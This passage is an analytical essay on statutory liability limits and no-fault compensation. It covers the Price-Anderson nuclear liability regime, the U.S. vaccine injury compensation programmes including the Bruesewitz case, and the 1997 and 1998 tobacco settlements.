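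The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1978, holding that a cap was a rational way to bring private companies into nuclear power. The Court accepted that $560 million might not cover every conceivable accident, but it considered damage above that amount extremely unlikely and gave weight to Congress's promise to act if it occurred.

The Court also found that the Act gave victims a "reasonably just substitute" for the right to sue, the test it had mentioned in the 1917 workers' compensation case. Victims gained an assured fund and would not have to prove fault after a severe accident. Without the Act, they would have had to sue a utility or manufacturer that might run out of money early. As in 1917, the Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires such a substitute.

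On safety, the Court answered that the cap did not weaken the NRC's review of licence applications, and that the utility itself would probably suffer the largest losses in an accident. Whether the utility would lose the most depends on how bad the accident is.

### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children living nearby to leave. Insurance adjusters advanced people money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend. Some families sent back money, several thousand dollars in total. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

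Insurers later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The NRC ruled that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver of defences did not apply. About 2,000 residents sued over their health, and the courts rejected those claims because the plaintiffs lacked evidence that they had received harmful doses. Litigation ended in 2003. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available from private insurance.

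The cleanup cost about $1 billion, about 14 times as much, which fits the Court's view that the utility would suffer most. The NRC then worried that other owners might be unable to pay for a cleanup, so it began to require insurance for that as well. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site.

Three Mile Island remains the largest case under Price-Anderson. No American accident has cost more than the private insurance available, so owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium.

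### What an accident costs a careless owner

Suppose an accident does $15.5 billion of harm to the public. The owner of the damaged reactor owes $158 million in retrospective premiums, about 1% of the total, and so does the owner of a perfectly run reactor a thousand miles away. Each company's payment depends on how many reactors it owns, not on whether it caused the accident.

The earlier model of care shows how weak this incentive is. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the accident would also destroy the owner's $5 billion plant. The precaution then reduces expected losses as follows.

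| Who benefits | Loss in an accident | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, through its own retrospective premium | $158 million | $7,900 |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $14.85 billion | $742,600 |
| Private liability insurers | $500 million | $25,000 |
| The owner, through its own plant | $5 billion | $250,000 |

The precaution is worth about $1 million a year to all of them together. If the owner has no insurance on the plant and its liability insurer gives no discount, the owner gains about $258,000 a year, so it would pay $200,000 a year for the precaution but not $500,000. Almost all of its financial incentive to take care comes from the risk of losing the plant. Property insurance weakens that incentive unless the insurer charges more for a badly run plant.

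The incentive to take precautions also depends on how many reactors a company owns. A company with 20 of the 95 reactors would owe $3.16 billion, and the precaution would save it $158,000 a year in expected premiums at each reactor where it had the same effect. A company that buys another's reactors therefore takes on more of the harm its own carelessness might cause.

Liability premiums are too small to add much incentive for safety. The average site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million in 2025 for $500 million of coverage. Even if a perfect safety record had eliminated the premium, the owner would have saved only that $1.1 million.

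Customers may also pay part of the cost. The statute lets the NRC postpone premiums that would cause undue hardship to the customers of a company with several reactors, which implies that some owners would recover the cost through electricity prices.

Companies that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy are even better protected. The department covers their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States. In exchange, it can fine them for breaking safety rules, though a non-profit contractor's fines cannot exceed the management fee paid under its contract. Staff who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal penalties. This separates punishing carelessness from compensating victims, as in Shavell's example of a fine paid on top of damages. The Department of Energy (2023) argues that its indemnity supports safe practices, though the department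 depends on these contractors.

### Licensing, insurers and pressure from other owners

Federal licensing applies regardless of an owner's liability. The NRC inspects plants and can shut them down, which cuts off their revenue. Insurers also inspect plants, and an insurer that has promised $500 million in coverage has a good reason to do so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) judges such efforts by whether they prevent more harm than the moral hazard of insurance creates. It concludes that insurers can be especially useful for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent them.

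The pool of retrospective premiums also gives owners a reason to watch one another. In the worked example, the other owners together gain almost three times as much from the precaution as the owner who must pay for it. No single company gains enough to make policing the others worthwhile, but an organisation acting for all of them could do it.

The nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. It grades the plant and shares the results with the industry's chief executives but does not publish them. The insurer that covers the owners' property uses the grades in setting premiums, so a poor grade can raise the owner's premiums as well as hurt its reputation. Gudgel's (2022) dissertation on insurance as a private regulator includes nuclear power among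 its case studies of insurers promoting safety.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, takes its title from the companies' belief that another accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against them all. They feared this much more than a retrospective premium, which was then only $5 million per reactor. Owners had faced the premiums for four years before they set up INPO in response to Three Mile Island. The timing suggests that sharing the cost of accidents was not enough to make companies police each other.

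Rees also shows how much INPO relied on the regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the company's leadership. The company was already losing money on the closed plant, and this time the peer pressure worked. Senior executives left the following year.

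American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s than at the time of Three Mile Island, so an industry with capped liability can become safer. But the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and no comparable group of American reactors operated without a cap, so it is impossible to tell from this improvement whether the industry would have done better with full liability.

### Estimates of the subsidy

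Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) valued the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor under the limits Congress set in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked the calculation in a comment on that article and arrived at about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the figure at about $600,000.

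These sums are small relative to a reactor's output. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The highest estimate amounts to about 0.28 cents per kilowatt-hour and the lowest to less than 0.01 cents, not adjusted for inflation.

The estimates differ so much because the subsidy depends on accidents that almost never happen. Its value is the yearly chance of an accident above the cap, multiplied by the average harm above the cap. Insurers' prices provide some evidence about accidents that cost a few hundred million dollars, but researchers must extrapolate to accidents a hundred times larger. Suppose such an accident does $100 billion of harm on average, or about $84 billion more than the present cap. The subsidy is then $84,000 a year per reactor if the yearly chance of one is one in a million, and $8.4 million if it is one in 10,000.

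Experience cannot show which is right, because even at odds of one in 10,000 per reactor per year, a fleet of 95 reactors would have about a 68% chance of running for 40 years without such an accident.

The estimates also depend on what the cap is compared with. It saves owners a good deal compared with compulsory insurance for all possible harm, but less compared with unlimited liability and no extra insurance, because a bankrupt owner would leave much of the harm unpaid anyway. Owners in the pool must also pay for accidents they did not cause. Supporters of Price-Anderson argue that it gives victims an assured source of payment that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

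### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

Japan's law set no cap on liability for nuclear accidents. It made the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for all damages and barred claims against anyone else, but it required the operator to have only ¥120 billion of financial cover per site, about $1.5 billion at the time. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites.

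TEPCO could not pay that much, and the government did not want Tokyo's electricity supplier to collapse. Within months, the government set up a public body to finance the compensation. TEPCO and the other nuclear operators had to contribute to this body, so Japan ended up with something like retrospective premiums. In 2012 the state took a controlling stake in TEPCO.

Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough either. In 2008 the company calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, but it did not build adequate defences before the 2011 accident. One accident cannot establish how liability affects safety in general, but TEPCO's legal exposure was far larger than anything it could pay. Trout notes that the prospect of a government rescue has the same effect as a shortage of assets.

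For a similar accident at three American reactors, the Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion. That figure counts the $500 million of private insurance once and the retrospective premiums three times, once for each reactor. If the law treated the disaster as a single accident, the limit would be about $16.3 billion. Compensation for the rest of a $90 billion loss, about $42 billion under the first limit or $74 billion under the second, would depend on Congress. Harm to the public on this scale also far exceeds the value of a plant, so the Supreme Court's argument that the utility would suffer most fails for accidents large enough to exceed the cap.

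### The extension to 2065 and the new reactors

The NRC's authority to cover new reactors was due to expire at the end of 2025, but in 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065. Reactors that already had cover would have kept it without the extension. According to *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, Congress also raised the cover for the Energy Department's contractors abroad from $500 million to $2 billion. It left the basic arrangement for large reactors unchanged.

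Many of the reactors companies now plan to build are much smaller, and the law treats reactors very differently depending on their size. Reactors of 100 megawatts or more belong to the pool, while smaller ones owe no retrospective premiums. Reactors of between 100 and 300 megawatts at one site count as a single reactor if together they produce no more than 1,300 megawatts.

| Plant | How the law counts it | Most it would owe after one accident, with the surcharge |
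|---|---|---|
| TerraPower's 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming | One large reactor | $165.9 million |
| Holtec's two planned 340-megawatt reactors in Michigan | Two large reactors | $331.8 million |
| Six reactors of 120 megawatts | One large reactor | $165.9 million |
| Six reactors of 77 megawatts | Outside the pool | Nothing |

The owner of the six 77-megawatt reactors would need a single insurance policy of at most $74 million. For the smallest reactors, the minimum is $4.5 million. The federal government covers the remaining liability, up to a total of about $505 million to $560 million per accident. Congress has never raised that ceiling for inflation. Small reactors are therefore still covered on roughly the 1957 terms, with a small insurance policy backed by taxpayers and no contribution from other owners.

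This may matter little if small reactors cannot do much harm. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes new nuclear technology, wants liability requirements to match the lower risk of microreactors. *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* (Rispoli, 2026), written from within the insurance industry, advises developers to approach insurers early because nuclear cover is specialised and in short supply. In May 2026 the NRC proposed licensing rules for microreactors (Federal Register, 2026). The proposal would extend the existing insurance rules to them and let one policy, sized for a single reactor, cover every reactor at a site.

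The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is also changing the safety reviews that the Supreme Court relied on when it upheld the cap. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes it as possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. A separate final rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, lets commercial applicants draw on earlier government authorisations of demonstration reactors.

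The NRC says the final rule makes reviews more efficient and contributes to safety. State attorneys general object to the microreactor proposal, arguing in comments published by the California Attorney General that it would shield approved designs from later challenge without a sufficiently rigorous review. If reviews do become weaker, they will do less to make up for the low liability of small reactors' owners.

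The U.S. Senate's draft *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Deployment Act of 2026* (2026) would move some commercial reactors out of the NRC's system. It would let the Energy Department authorise reactors on federal land or for federal purposes, including selling electricity to federal power agencies. These projects would fall under the part of Price-Anderson that covers the department's contractors, so the government could pay for an accident instead of other reactor owners.

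Investors still care about protection from liability. In 2026 Japan agreed to help finance a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. By July the talks had stalled over fears that Japanese lenders might be liable for an American meltdown, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had assured the lenders they would not be liable, but had not yet put the promise in writing.

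## Vaccine injury compensation since 1986

Vaccine makers warned Congress in the 1980s, as reactor makers had in the 1950s, that lawsuits might drive them out of the market, and some had already left. In 1986 Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which created a no-fault fund, financed it with a tax on each dose and limited what injured people could claim from the makers. Injured people must apply to the fund first, but they can reject its decision and sue.

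### The lawsuits over whooping cough vaccine

Whooping cough, or pertussis, once killed about 4,000 Americans a year, most of them infants. By the 1980s vaccination had cut that to about 12 a year. Children received the vaccine in a combined injection called DTP, which also protected against diphtheria and tetanus. The pertussis part, which contained whole killed bacteria, often caused fever and soreness, and many parents also blamed it for seizures and lasting brain damage. Scientists disagreed about whether it caused brain damage, and later research traced some cases to genetic forms of epilepsy.

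Between 1978 and 1981, families filed nine product-liability suits against makers of the DTP vaccine. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American makers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 caused a national shortage. Companies that stayed in the vaccine business raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) by the health policy organisation KFF.

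The standard model of liability fits vaccines badly. A fully liable maker pays for all the harm a vaccine causes but collects only the price of the dose. Much of the benefit goes to people other than those vaccinated, because vaccinated children are less likely to spread disease. A maker may therefore reasonably stop selling a vaccine that does far more good than harm.

Many families found that winning compensation in court took too long and cost too much, even for a genuine injury. Some parents were already refusing the vaccine.

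### A claim from petition to payment

An injured person, or the parent of an injured child, files a petition against the health secretary, not the vaccine maker, in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Government doctors review the medical records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government. A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, decides the case without a jury.

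The burden of proof depends on the Vaccine Injury Table, a federal list of the injuries associated with each vaccine and the time within which symptoms must begin. The table covers 14 injuries and 16 types of vaccine. If an injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government must prove otherwise. Anyone whose injury does not match must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it, which requires a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

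The fund pays for medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It pays the estate $250,000 for a death. Congress has not raised either amount since 1986, though prices have roughly tripled. The fund also pays the petitioner's lawyer, even if the petitioner loses, as long as the claim was reasonable and brought in good faith. The lawyer may not charge the client anything more.

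Petitioners may reject the outcome and sue the vaccine's maker, but they then lose any award. If they accept the outcome, they give up the right to sue. They may also withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). Justice Department records cited in the *Bruesewitz* case showed that 99.8% of successful petitioners had accepted their awards.

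Hannah Bruesewitz's parents were among the families who lost. Hannah was six months old in April 1992 when she began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP injection. She had more than 100 in the next month. Her parents filed a petition in April 1995, and the special master rejected it in December 2002, though the fund paid $126,800 for the family's legal fees and costs. They sued in 2005 and lost in the Supreme Court in 2011.

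The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which helps run the programme, publishes monthly totals. The table uses HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026).

| | October 1988 to 1 August 2026 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions filed | 30,096 | 1,300 |
| Petitions decided | 26,670 | 1,307 |
| Petitions compensated | 13,310 | 1,049 |
| Paid to petitioners | $5.02 billion | $142.9 million |
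| Paid for their lawyers' fees and costs | $650 million | $63.8 million |
| Legal payments per dollar of award | 13 cents | 45 cents |

Half of all decided petitions have succeeded, including 80% of those decided in 2025. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury, so a payment is weak evidence that it did.

Over the life of the programme, legal payments per dollar of compensation have been far below the dollar or more that Shavell reports for ordinary lawsuits. That comparison leaves out the cost of the government's lawyers, doctors and special masters, which Congress pays for separately. The programme's cost advantage has also shrunk. The average award fell from about $780,000 in 1998 to $138,000 in 2025, and a small claim can still take a lot of legal work.

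Congress wanted petitions decided within 240 days, but decisions take two to three years on average, and more than 3,400 petitions are pending. The law allows only eight special masters to decide them, so each has over 400. Yearly filings rose 62% between 2015 and 2025.

### A tax of 75 cents a dose

A federal excise tax on vaccines funds the compensation. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25. The rate does not depend on how many people a manufacturer's vaccine injures.

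The tax has little to do with risk, according to HRSA's figures. Of petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the fund compensated about 3.1 per million doses of influenza vaccine distributed and about 0.4 per million doses of hepatitis A vaccine. The tax on both is 75 cents a dose. At the average award in 2025, influenza claims cost the fund about 42 cents a dose. A company that halved the injuries from its influenza vaccine would save the fund about 21 cents a dose but would not save any money itself.

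Until 1997 the tax varied by type of vaccine, at $4.56 a dose for DTP and 29 cents for polio, but every maker of a given type paid the same rate. Makers owed as much on a newer, gentler pertussis vaccine as on the old one, so even then the tax did not reward a safer design.

Experience rating would be possible for influenza vaccine, which leads to more than 400 compensated petitions a year, but much less reliable for hepatitis A vaccine, which leads to about five. Charging the maker could also be a mistake, because many influenza petitions concern shoulder injuries, which happen when someone places the needle badly. The Act protects doctors and pharmacies as well as makers, but they don't pay more into the fund when their staff inject people carelessly.

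Buyers pay the tax as part of the vaccine's price, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in *Bruesewitz*. Vaccine makers could be said to fund the programme only if the tax reduced their sales, and she saw no evidence that it did. A fall in sales would also be unwelcome, because fewer vaccinations mean more disease.

The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, according to KFF, enough for almost 15 years of spending at that year's rate of $314 million. The tax brought in $131 million that year, less than the $169 million earned in interest on the balance.

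### The argument in *Bruesewitz*

The Act protects makers from claims over side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the vaccine was properly prepared and came with proper warnings. Hannah's parents argued that Lederle could have avoided her injury by using a safer design. Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, replied that the Act ruled out any argument about design. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Wyeth by six votes to two. People can still sue over a badly made batch or, in some circumstances, a poor warning.

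The justices decided the case on the wording of the statute, but they also argued about safety. Justice Antonin Scalia, for the majority, wrote that lawsuits over vaccine design prompt better designs and compensate injured people. In his view, the Act provides for both in other ways. The health secretary must promote vaccines with fewer side effects, a national programme sets research priorities, and makers and doctors must report bad reactions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can revoke the licence of an unsafe vaccine.

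Scalia also doubted that juries could judge a vaccine's design well. A company can often make a vaccine a little safer by giving up some effectiveness. It was also unclear whether a jury should compare a vaccine with a product the FDA had approved, one sold only abroad, or one that existed only in a laboratory.

Justice Stephen Breyer argued that, since nearly everyone who wins compensation accepts it, most of those who sue would be people whose claims the special masters had rejected. Juries would then be second-guessing experts in the cases where the two were most likely to disagree.

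Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, answered by describing a system with "only carrots and no sticks", in which no federal law requires a maker to improve its vaccine as science advances. The FDA reviews only the designs that companies choose to submit. It checks whether each is safe and effective, not whether the company could have designed a better one, and it cannot revoke a licence just because a better design has become possible. Competition was also weak, because most routine childhood vaccines had only one or two makers.

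She also thought another flood of lawsuits was unlikely. Makers of prescription drugs had faced lawsuits over the design of their products for decades without shortages resulting. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because two companies had stopped making the DTP vaccine.

The majority called her doubts about federal agencies "probably questionable" but did not try to refute them because it considered them irrelevant to what Congress had written. Her point about the law is sound. The measures on Scalia's list work best against dangers that nobody has noticed yet, which reporting and research can uncover. They do much less when a side effect is well known and the maker could remove it at some expense.

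### Safer vaccines after 1986

Pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine is the obvious test because its side effects were well known. The acellular vaccine that replaced the older whole-cell version contains a few purified parts of the bacterium and causes less fever and soreness. Japan briefly suspended the whole-cell vaccine after two infants died, and whooping cough returned as fewer parents accepted the injection. Japan adopted the acellular vaccine in 1981. The FDA licensed acellular vaccine for older children in 1991 and for infants in 1996. Federal advisers recommended it for every dose in 1997, and Wyeth stopped making DTP, the whole-cell combination vaccine, the next year.

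A safer design did replace the old one while the Act was in force, but it reached American infants 15 years after Japan adopted it. The Act's protection from lawsuits may have had little to do with either the change or the delay. Makers had begun work on the new vaccine when lawsuits were at their height, and the U.S. government helped pay for the large European trials that tested it in infants. Makers also could not be sure in the 1990s that the Act protected them from suits over a vaccine's design, because the Supreme Court did not settle the question until 2011. Georgia's highest court had allowed such suits in 2008.

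The new vaccine also supports Scalia's remark about trade-offs. Its protection fades sooner than the old vaccine's, which is one reason whooping cough came back. The United States reported more than 48,000 cases in 2012. A jury in 1990 that heard only about an injured child might have given too little weight to this drawback.

Petition counts do not help in judging the change from DTP to its acellular successor. HRSA has received 3,986 petitions over DTP and 619 over the acellular vaccine, but thousands of the DTP petitions arrived in 1990 and 1991, when families could still claim for injuries from before the programme began.

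The change in polio vaccines is a clearer example of officials forcing a change. The oral vaccine contained live, weakened virus and paralysed about eight Americans a year, while the injected vaccine could not cause polio. In 2000 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending the oral vaccine for routine use, and American doctors stopped giving it. Unlike most customers, doctors and federal advisers can compare two products and refuse the worse one, but only if a second vaccine exists. Sotomayor noted that the CDC compares products already on the market and does not consider whether a company could have designed a safer one.

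Monitoring quickly revealed a problem with RotaShield, Wyeth's vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The CDC suspended its recommendation that month, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 10,000.

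Those 15 reports came through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from doctors, vaccine makers and the public. VAERS reports can reveal a possible problem but can't show that a vaccine caused an illness, because many illnesses begin soon after a vaccination by chance, and many real reactions go unreported. Researchers investigate possible problems using patient records from large health care organisations, comparing how often an illness occurs in people with and without a recent vaccination.

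Wyeth lost a new product about a year after launch, a serious penalty even without a lawsuit. The next two rotavirus vaccines each went through a trial of more than 60,000 infants, partly to look for the same injury. The RotaShield case shows that monitoring can catch a new danger and that a maker has commercial reasons to avoid one. It offers little evidence about Sotomayor's concern, which was a known side effect of a vaccine that officials still consider worth using.

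Congress gave that problem to the government. The U.S. Code requires the health secretary to improve vaccines and their monitoring in order to reduce adverse reactions. It also requires a task force of the heads of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the FDA and the CDC, and periodic reports to Congress. The government disbanded the task force in 1998, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS Reinstates Federal Panel to Oversee Children's Vaccines* (2025). Thirteen years later, with the task force still disbanded, the Supreme Court relied on the secretary's duty as one of the substitutes for lawsuits.

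Federal agencies kept working on vaccine safety in those years. But while injured people can sue a company that neglects its duty to them, and the money comes out of its profits, a health secretary who lets a committee lapse faces no comparable penalty.

It is hard to credit the liability shield with much of the rest of the record either. Deaths from whooping cough had fallen almost to zero before 1986. The number of covered vaccines has risen from six to 16, but new science, federal purchasing and the prices of newer vaccines also drew companies in. The Act probably did steady supply, since no more DTP makers left the market after it took effect because of lawsuits on the scale of those in the early 1980s. It did not restore much competition, and most routine childhood vaccines still had only one or two makers in 2011. The number of compensated petitions per dose can't show whether vaccines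 became safer, because the government has changed the injury table. The largest recent addition, shoulder injury in 2017, brought many new claims for harm unrelated to vaccine design.

### Broader immunity in an emergency

Vaccines for a declared health emergency come under a different law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. Congress feared that companies would hesitate to supply vaccines and drugs during a pandemic or a biological attack, so it gave makers, distributors and people who administer the products immunity from almost all claims, including claims over design. The main exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

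Injured people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which is much less generous than the childhood vaccine programme.

| | Childhood vaccine programme | Emergency programme |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | General federal spending |
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeal to the courts | HRSA staff, with no appeal to the courts |
| Time limit for an injury claim | Three years from the first symptom | One year from vaccination |
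| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid by the fund | Not covered |
| Lawsuit after an unsuccessful claim | Allowed, but not over design | Barred in nearly all cases |
| Decided claims found eligible | 50% | 1.9% |

Applicants must show that the product directly caused a serious physical injury. COVID-19 vaccines have no injury table, so each applicant has to prove the cause individually. Applicants get no hearing and no help paying a lawyer.

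The programme was built for small emergencies. It received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 in response to the pandemic, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *COVID-19* reports that HRSA had decided only a quarter of all claims by June 2024. HRSA has since sped up, and its *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 8,004 decisions out of 14,760 claims by June 2026. By then, HRSA had found 149 people eligible and paid 90 of them.

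KFF counts 10,981 claims for COVID-19 vaccines alone by March 2026. HRSA had decided 6,827 of them and found 95 eligible. Anyone can file a claim, and HRSA rejects some because the medical records never arrive, so the low rate does not prove that it turned away thousands of people with genuine vaccine injuries. Still, a person with a real injury has a worse chance of compensation in this programme than in the older one, where the deadline is longer and petitioners pay nothing for a lawyer.

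Of the 81 payments that KFF examined, 60 were under $10,000. One person with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, received $30.93, according to HRSA (2025). The programme pays only for expenses that insurance and other benefits do not cover. The largest payment was $5.9 million, for a rare clotting disorder after a COVID-19 vaccination.

Vaccine makers still faced pressure from regulators and competitors. Federal officials paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in April 2021, less than two months after authorising it, because of six reported cases of that disorder among nearly seven million doses. The company had almost complete immunity from lawsuits and had paid nothing into a compensation fund, but it could not stop regulators from acting on the reports. It later lost most of its American market to competing vaccines.

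### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who now oversees both programmes, distrusts many vaccines and founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office. In 2025 he said the older programme had sunk into inefficiency, favouritism and corruption, but KFF notes that he offered no evidence.

In August 2025 his department revived the task force on safer childhood vaccines. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the task force is to recommend ways to reduce side effects, improve reporting and support research, and must report to Congress within two years and every two years after that. This formally restores a safeguard missing since 1998, but its value will depend on whether the task force's members follow the evidence.

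Kennedy also wants the fund to cover more injuries, including autism. In the 2000s, special masters examined at length whether vaccines cause autism and found no link. Research since then has found none either. The secretary can change the injury table without a vote in Congress, but must first consult an expert commission and allow 180 days for public comment. Opponents could then challenge the change in court.

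Adding autism to the injuries the fund covers could bankrupt it. At $1 million a child, its entire balance would pay for about 4,660 awards, fewer than the roughly 5,000 autism petitions pending when the Supreme Court decided *Bruesewitz*. An empty fund would leave injured people with less to gain from the bargain and give Congress a reason to reconsider it.

Vaccine recommendations also affect what the programme covers, because a new vaccine can join only after the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women and Congress taxes it. Kennedy replaced all 17 members of the committee that advises on those recommendations. In January 2026 the CDC dropped several vaccines from its universal childhood schedule, including those for influenza and rotavirus. In March a federal court blocked key parts of the changes and found that Kennedy and his department had broken the law in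 remaking the committee. The order has kept the committee from meeting, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

That October report also described a new campaign to document health problems after vaccination. The NIH opened a clinic for patients who report them, and the government proposed paying doctors to send reports to VAERS. Better reporting could expose real dangers sooner, but paying doctors would produce more reports even if vaccines had become no more dangerous, so any increase would need to be checked against patient records.

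Congress has done less. Bills to appoint more special masters, raise the $250,000 limits and move COVID-19 vaccines into the older programme had not advanced by May 2026. Those vaccines will remain under the emergency programme until the end of 2029, although the emergency ended in 2023.

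## The tobacco settlements of 1997 and 1998, and Meta's settlement of 2026

Cigarette companies tried twice to buy protection from lawsuits. In June 1997 they agreed to a national deal that would have limited smokers' right to sue. Only Congress could impose such limits, and it refused. In November 1998 the companies settled with the states alone, and smokers could still sue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a similar settlement with most states in August 2026 over harm to children.

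Governments brought these lawsuits and received most of the money. The 1998 agreement created no fund from which sick smokers could claim.

### Why the states sued

Smokers had been suing cigarette makers since 1954 and had collected almost nothing. Juries tended to think that smokers had knowingly accepted the risk, much as judges had once thought about injured workers. In 1994 Mississippi avoided this problem by suing for what it had spent on treating poor smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, since the state itself had not chosen to smoke. By mid-1997 about 40 states had sued. Leaked documents showing that executives had long known nicotine was addictive made the suits more dangerous to the companies.

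### The national deal of June 1997

The companies offered $368.5 billion over 25 years, an average of about $14.7 billion a year. They also accepted tight limits on advertising and some regulation of nicotine by the FDA. In return, the deal would have settled the states' suits and restricted everyone else's:

- Smokers could no longer bring class actions, in which many people sue together. Each would have had to sue alone, at great expense.
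- Nobody could win punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, for the companies' past conduct.
- The companies would pay no more in damages each year than a third of that year's payment under the deal, or $5 billion once the payment reached $15 billion.
- For every dollar they paid in damages, the companies could take 80 cents off their yearly payment.

The 80-cent deduction would have weakened even the lawsuits the deal still allowed. A smoker who won $100 million would have cost the companies only $20 million, and the other $80 million would have come out of money meant for the public.

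The deal did tie one payment to results. Teenage smoking would have had to fall by 30% in five years, 50% in seven and 60% in ten. The industry would have owed $80 million a year for each percentage point by which it missed a target, up to $2 billion. But the companies would have divided this penalty by market share, regardless of whose brands teenagers smoked. A company with a tenth of the market that brought the industry one point closer to the target would have saved itself $8 million and its rivals $72 million. A company could also have recovered up to three-quarters of its penalty by showing that it had made reasonable efforts.

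### Why Congress let it die

The states could give up their own claims but not their citizens'. Barring class actions nationwide and giving the FDA new powers both required a federal law. The companies therefore had to take the deal to Congress, which had not negotiated it and could change both what they gave and what they received.

Public health leaders, including former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and former FDA head David Kessler, attacked the deal for protecting tobacco companies from lawsuits and restricting how the FDA could regulate nicotine. In April 1998 a Senate committee approved a bill sponsored by Senator John McCain that raised the payments to about $516 billion and left out the limits on class actions and punitive damages. Of the protections from lawsuits, it kept only a yearly ceiling of $6.5 billion on damages.

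The companies withdrew their support within days and spent about $40 million on advertisements that described the bill as a tax increase. In May the Senate voted to remove the ceiling as well. The bill would now have required the industry to pay far more than it had offered, with almost no protection in return. On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three fewer than the number required, and the bill did not advance.

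Opponents of immunity and opponents of taxes together defeated the proposal. Congress could have taxed cigarettes without the industry's consent, but the companies would probably have challenged many of the advertising limits on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. The government therefore had reason to want their agreement, which they would not give without protection from lawsuits.

### What the states released in 1998

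Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately, for about $40 billion in all, when the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies in November 1998. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, 52 attorneys general signed, including those of territories and the District of Columbia, and more than 45 companies eventually joined.

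| | Proposal of June 1997 | Master Settlement Agreement of 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | About $206 billion, continuing afterwards |
| States' claims | Settled | Settled |
| Class actions by smokers | Barred | Still allowed |
| Punitive damages for past conduct | Barred | Still allowed |
| Yearly ceiling on damages | One-third of the yearly payment | None |
| Penalty if teenage smoking did not fall enough | Up to $2 billion a year | None |
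| FDA regulation of nicotine | Yes, with restrictions | None |
| Act of Congress | Needed | Not needed |

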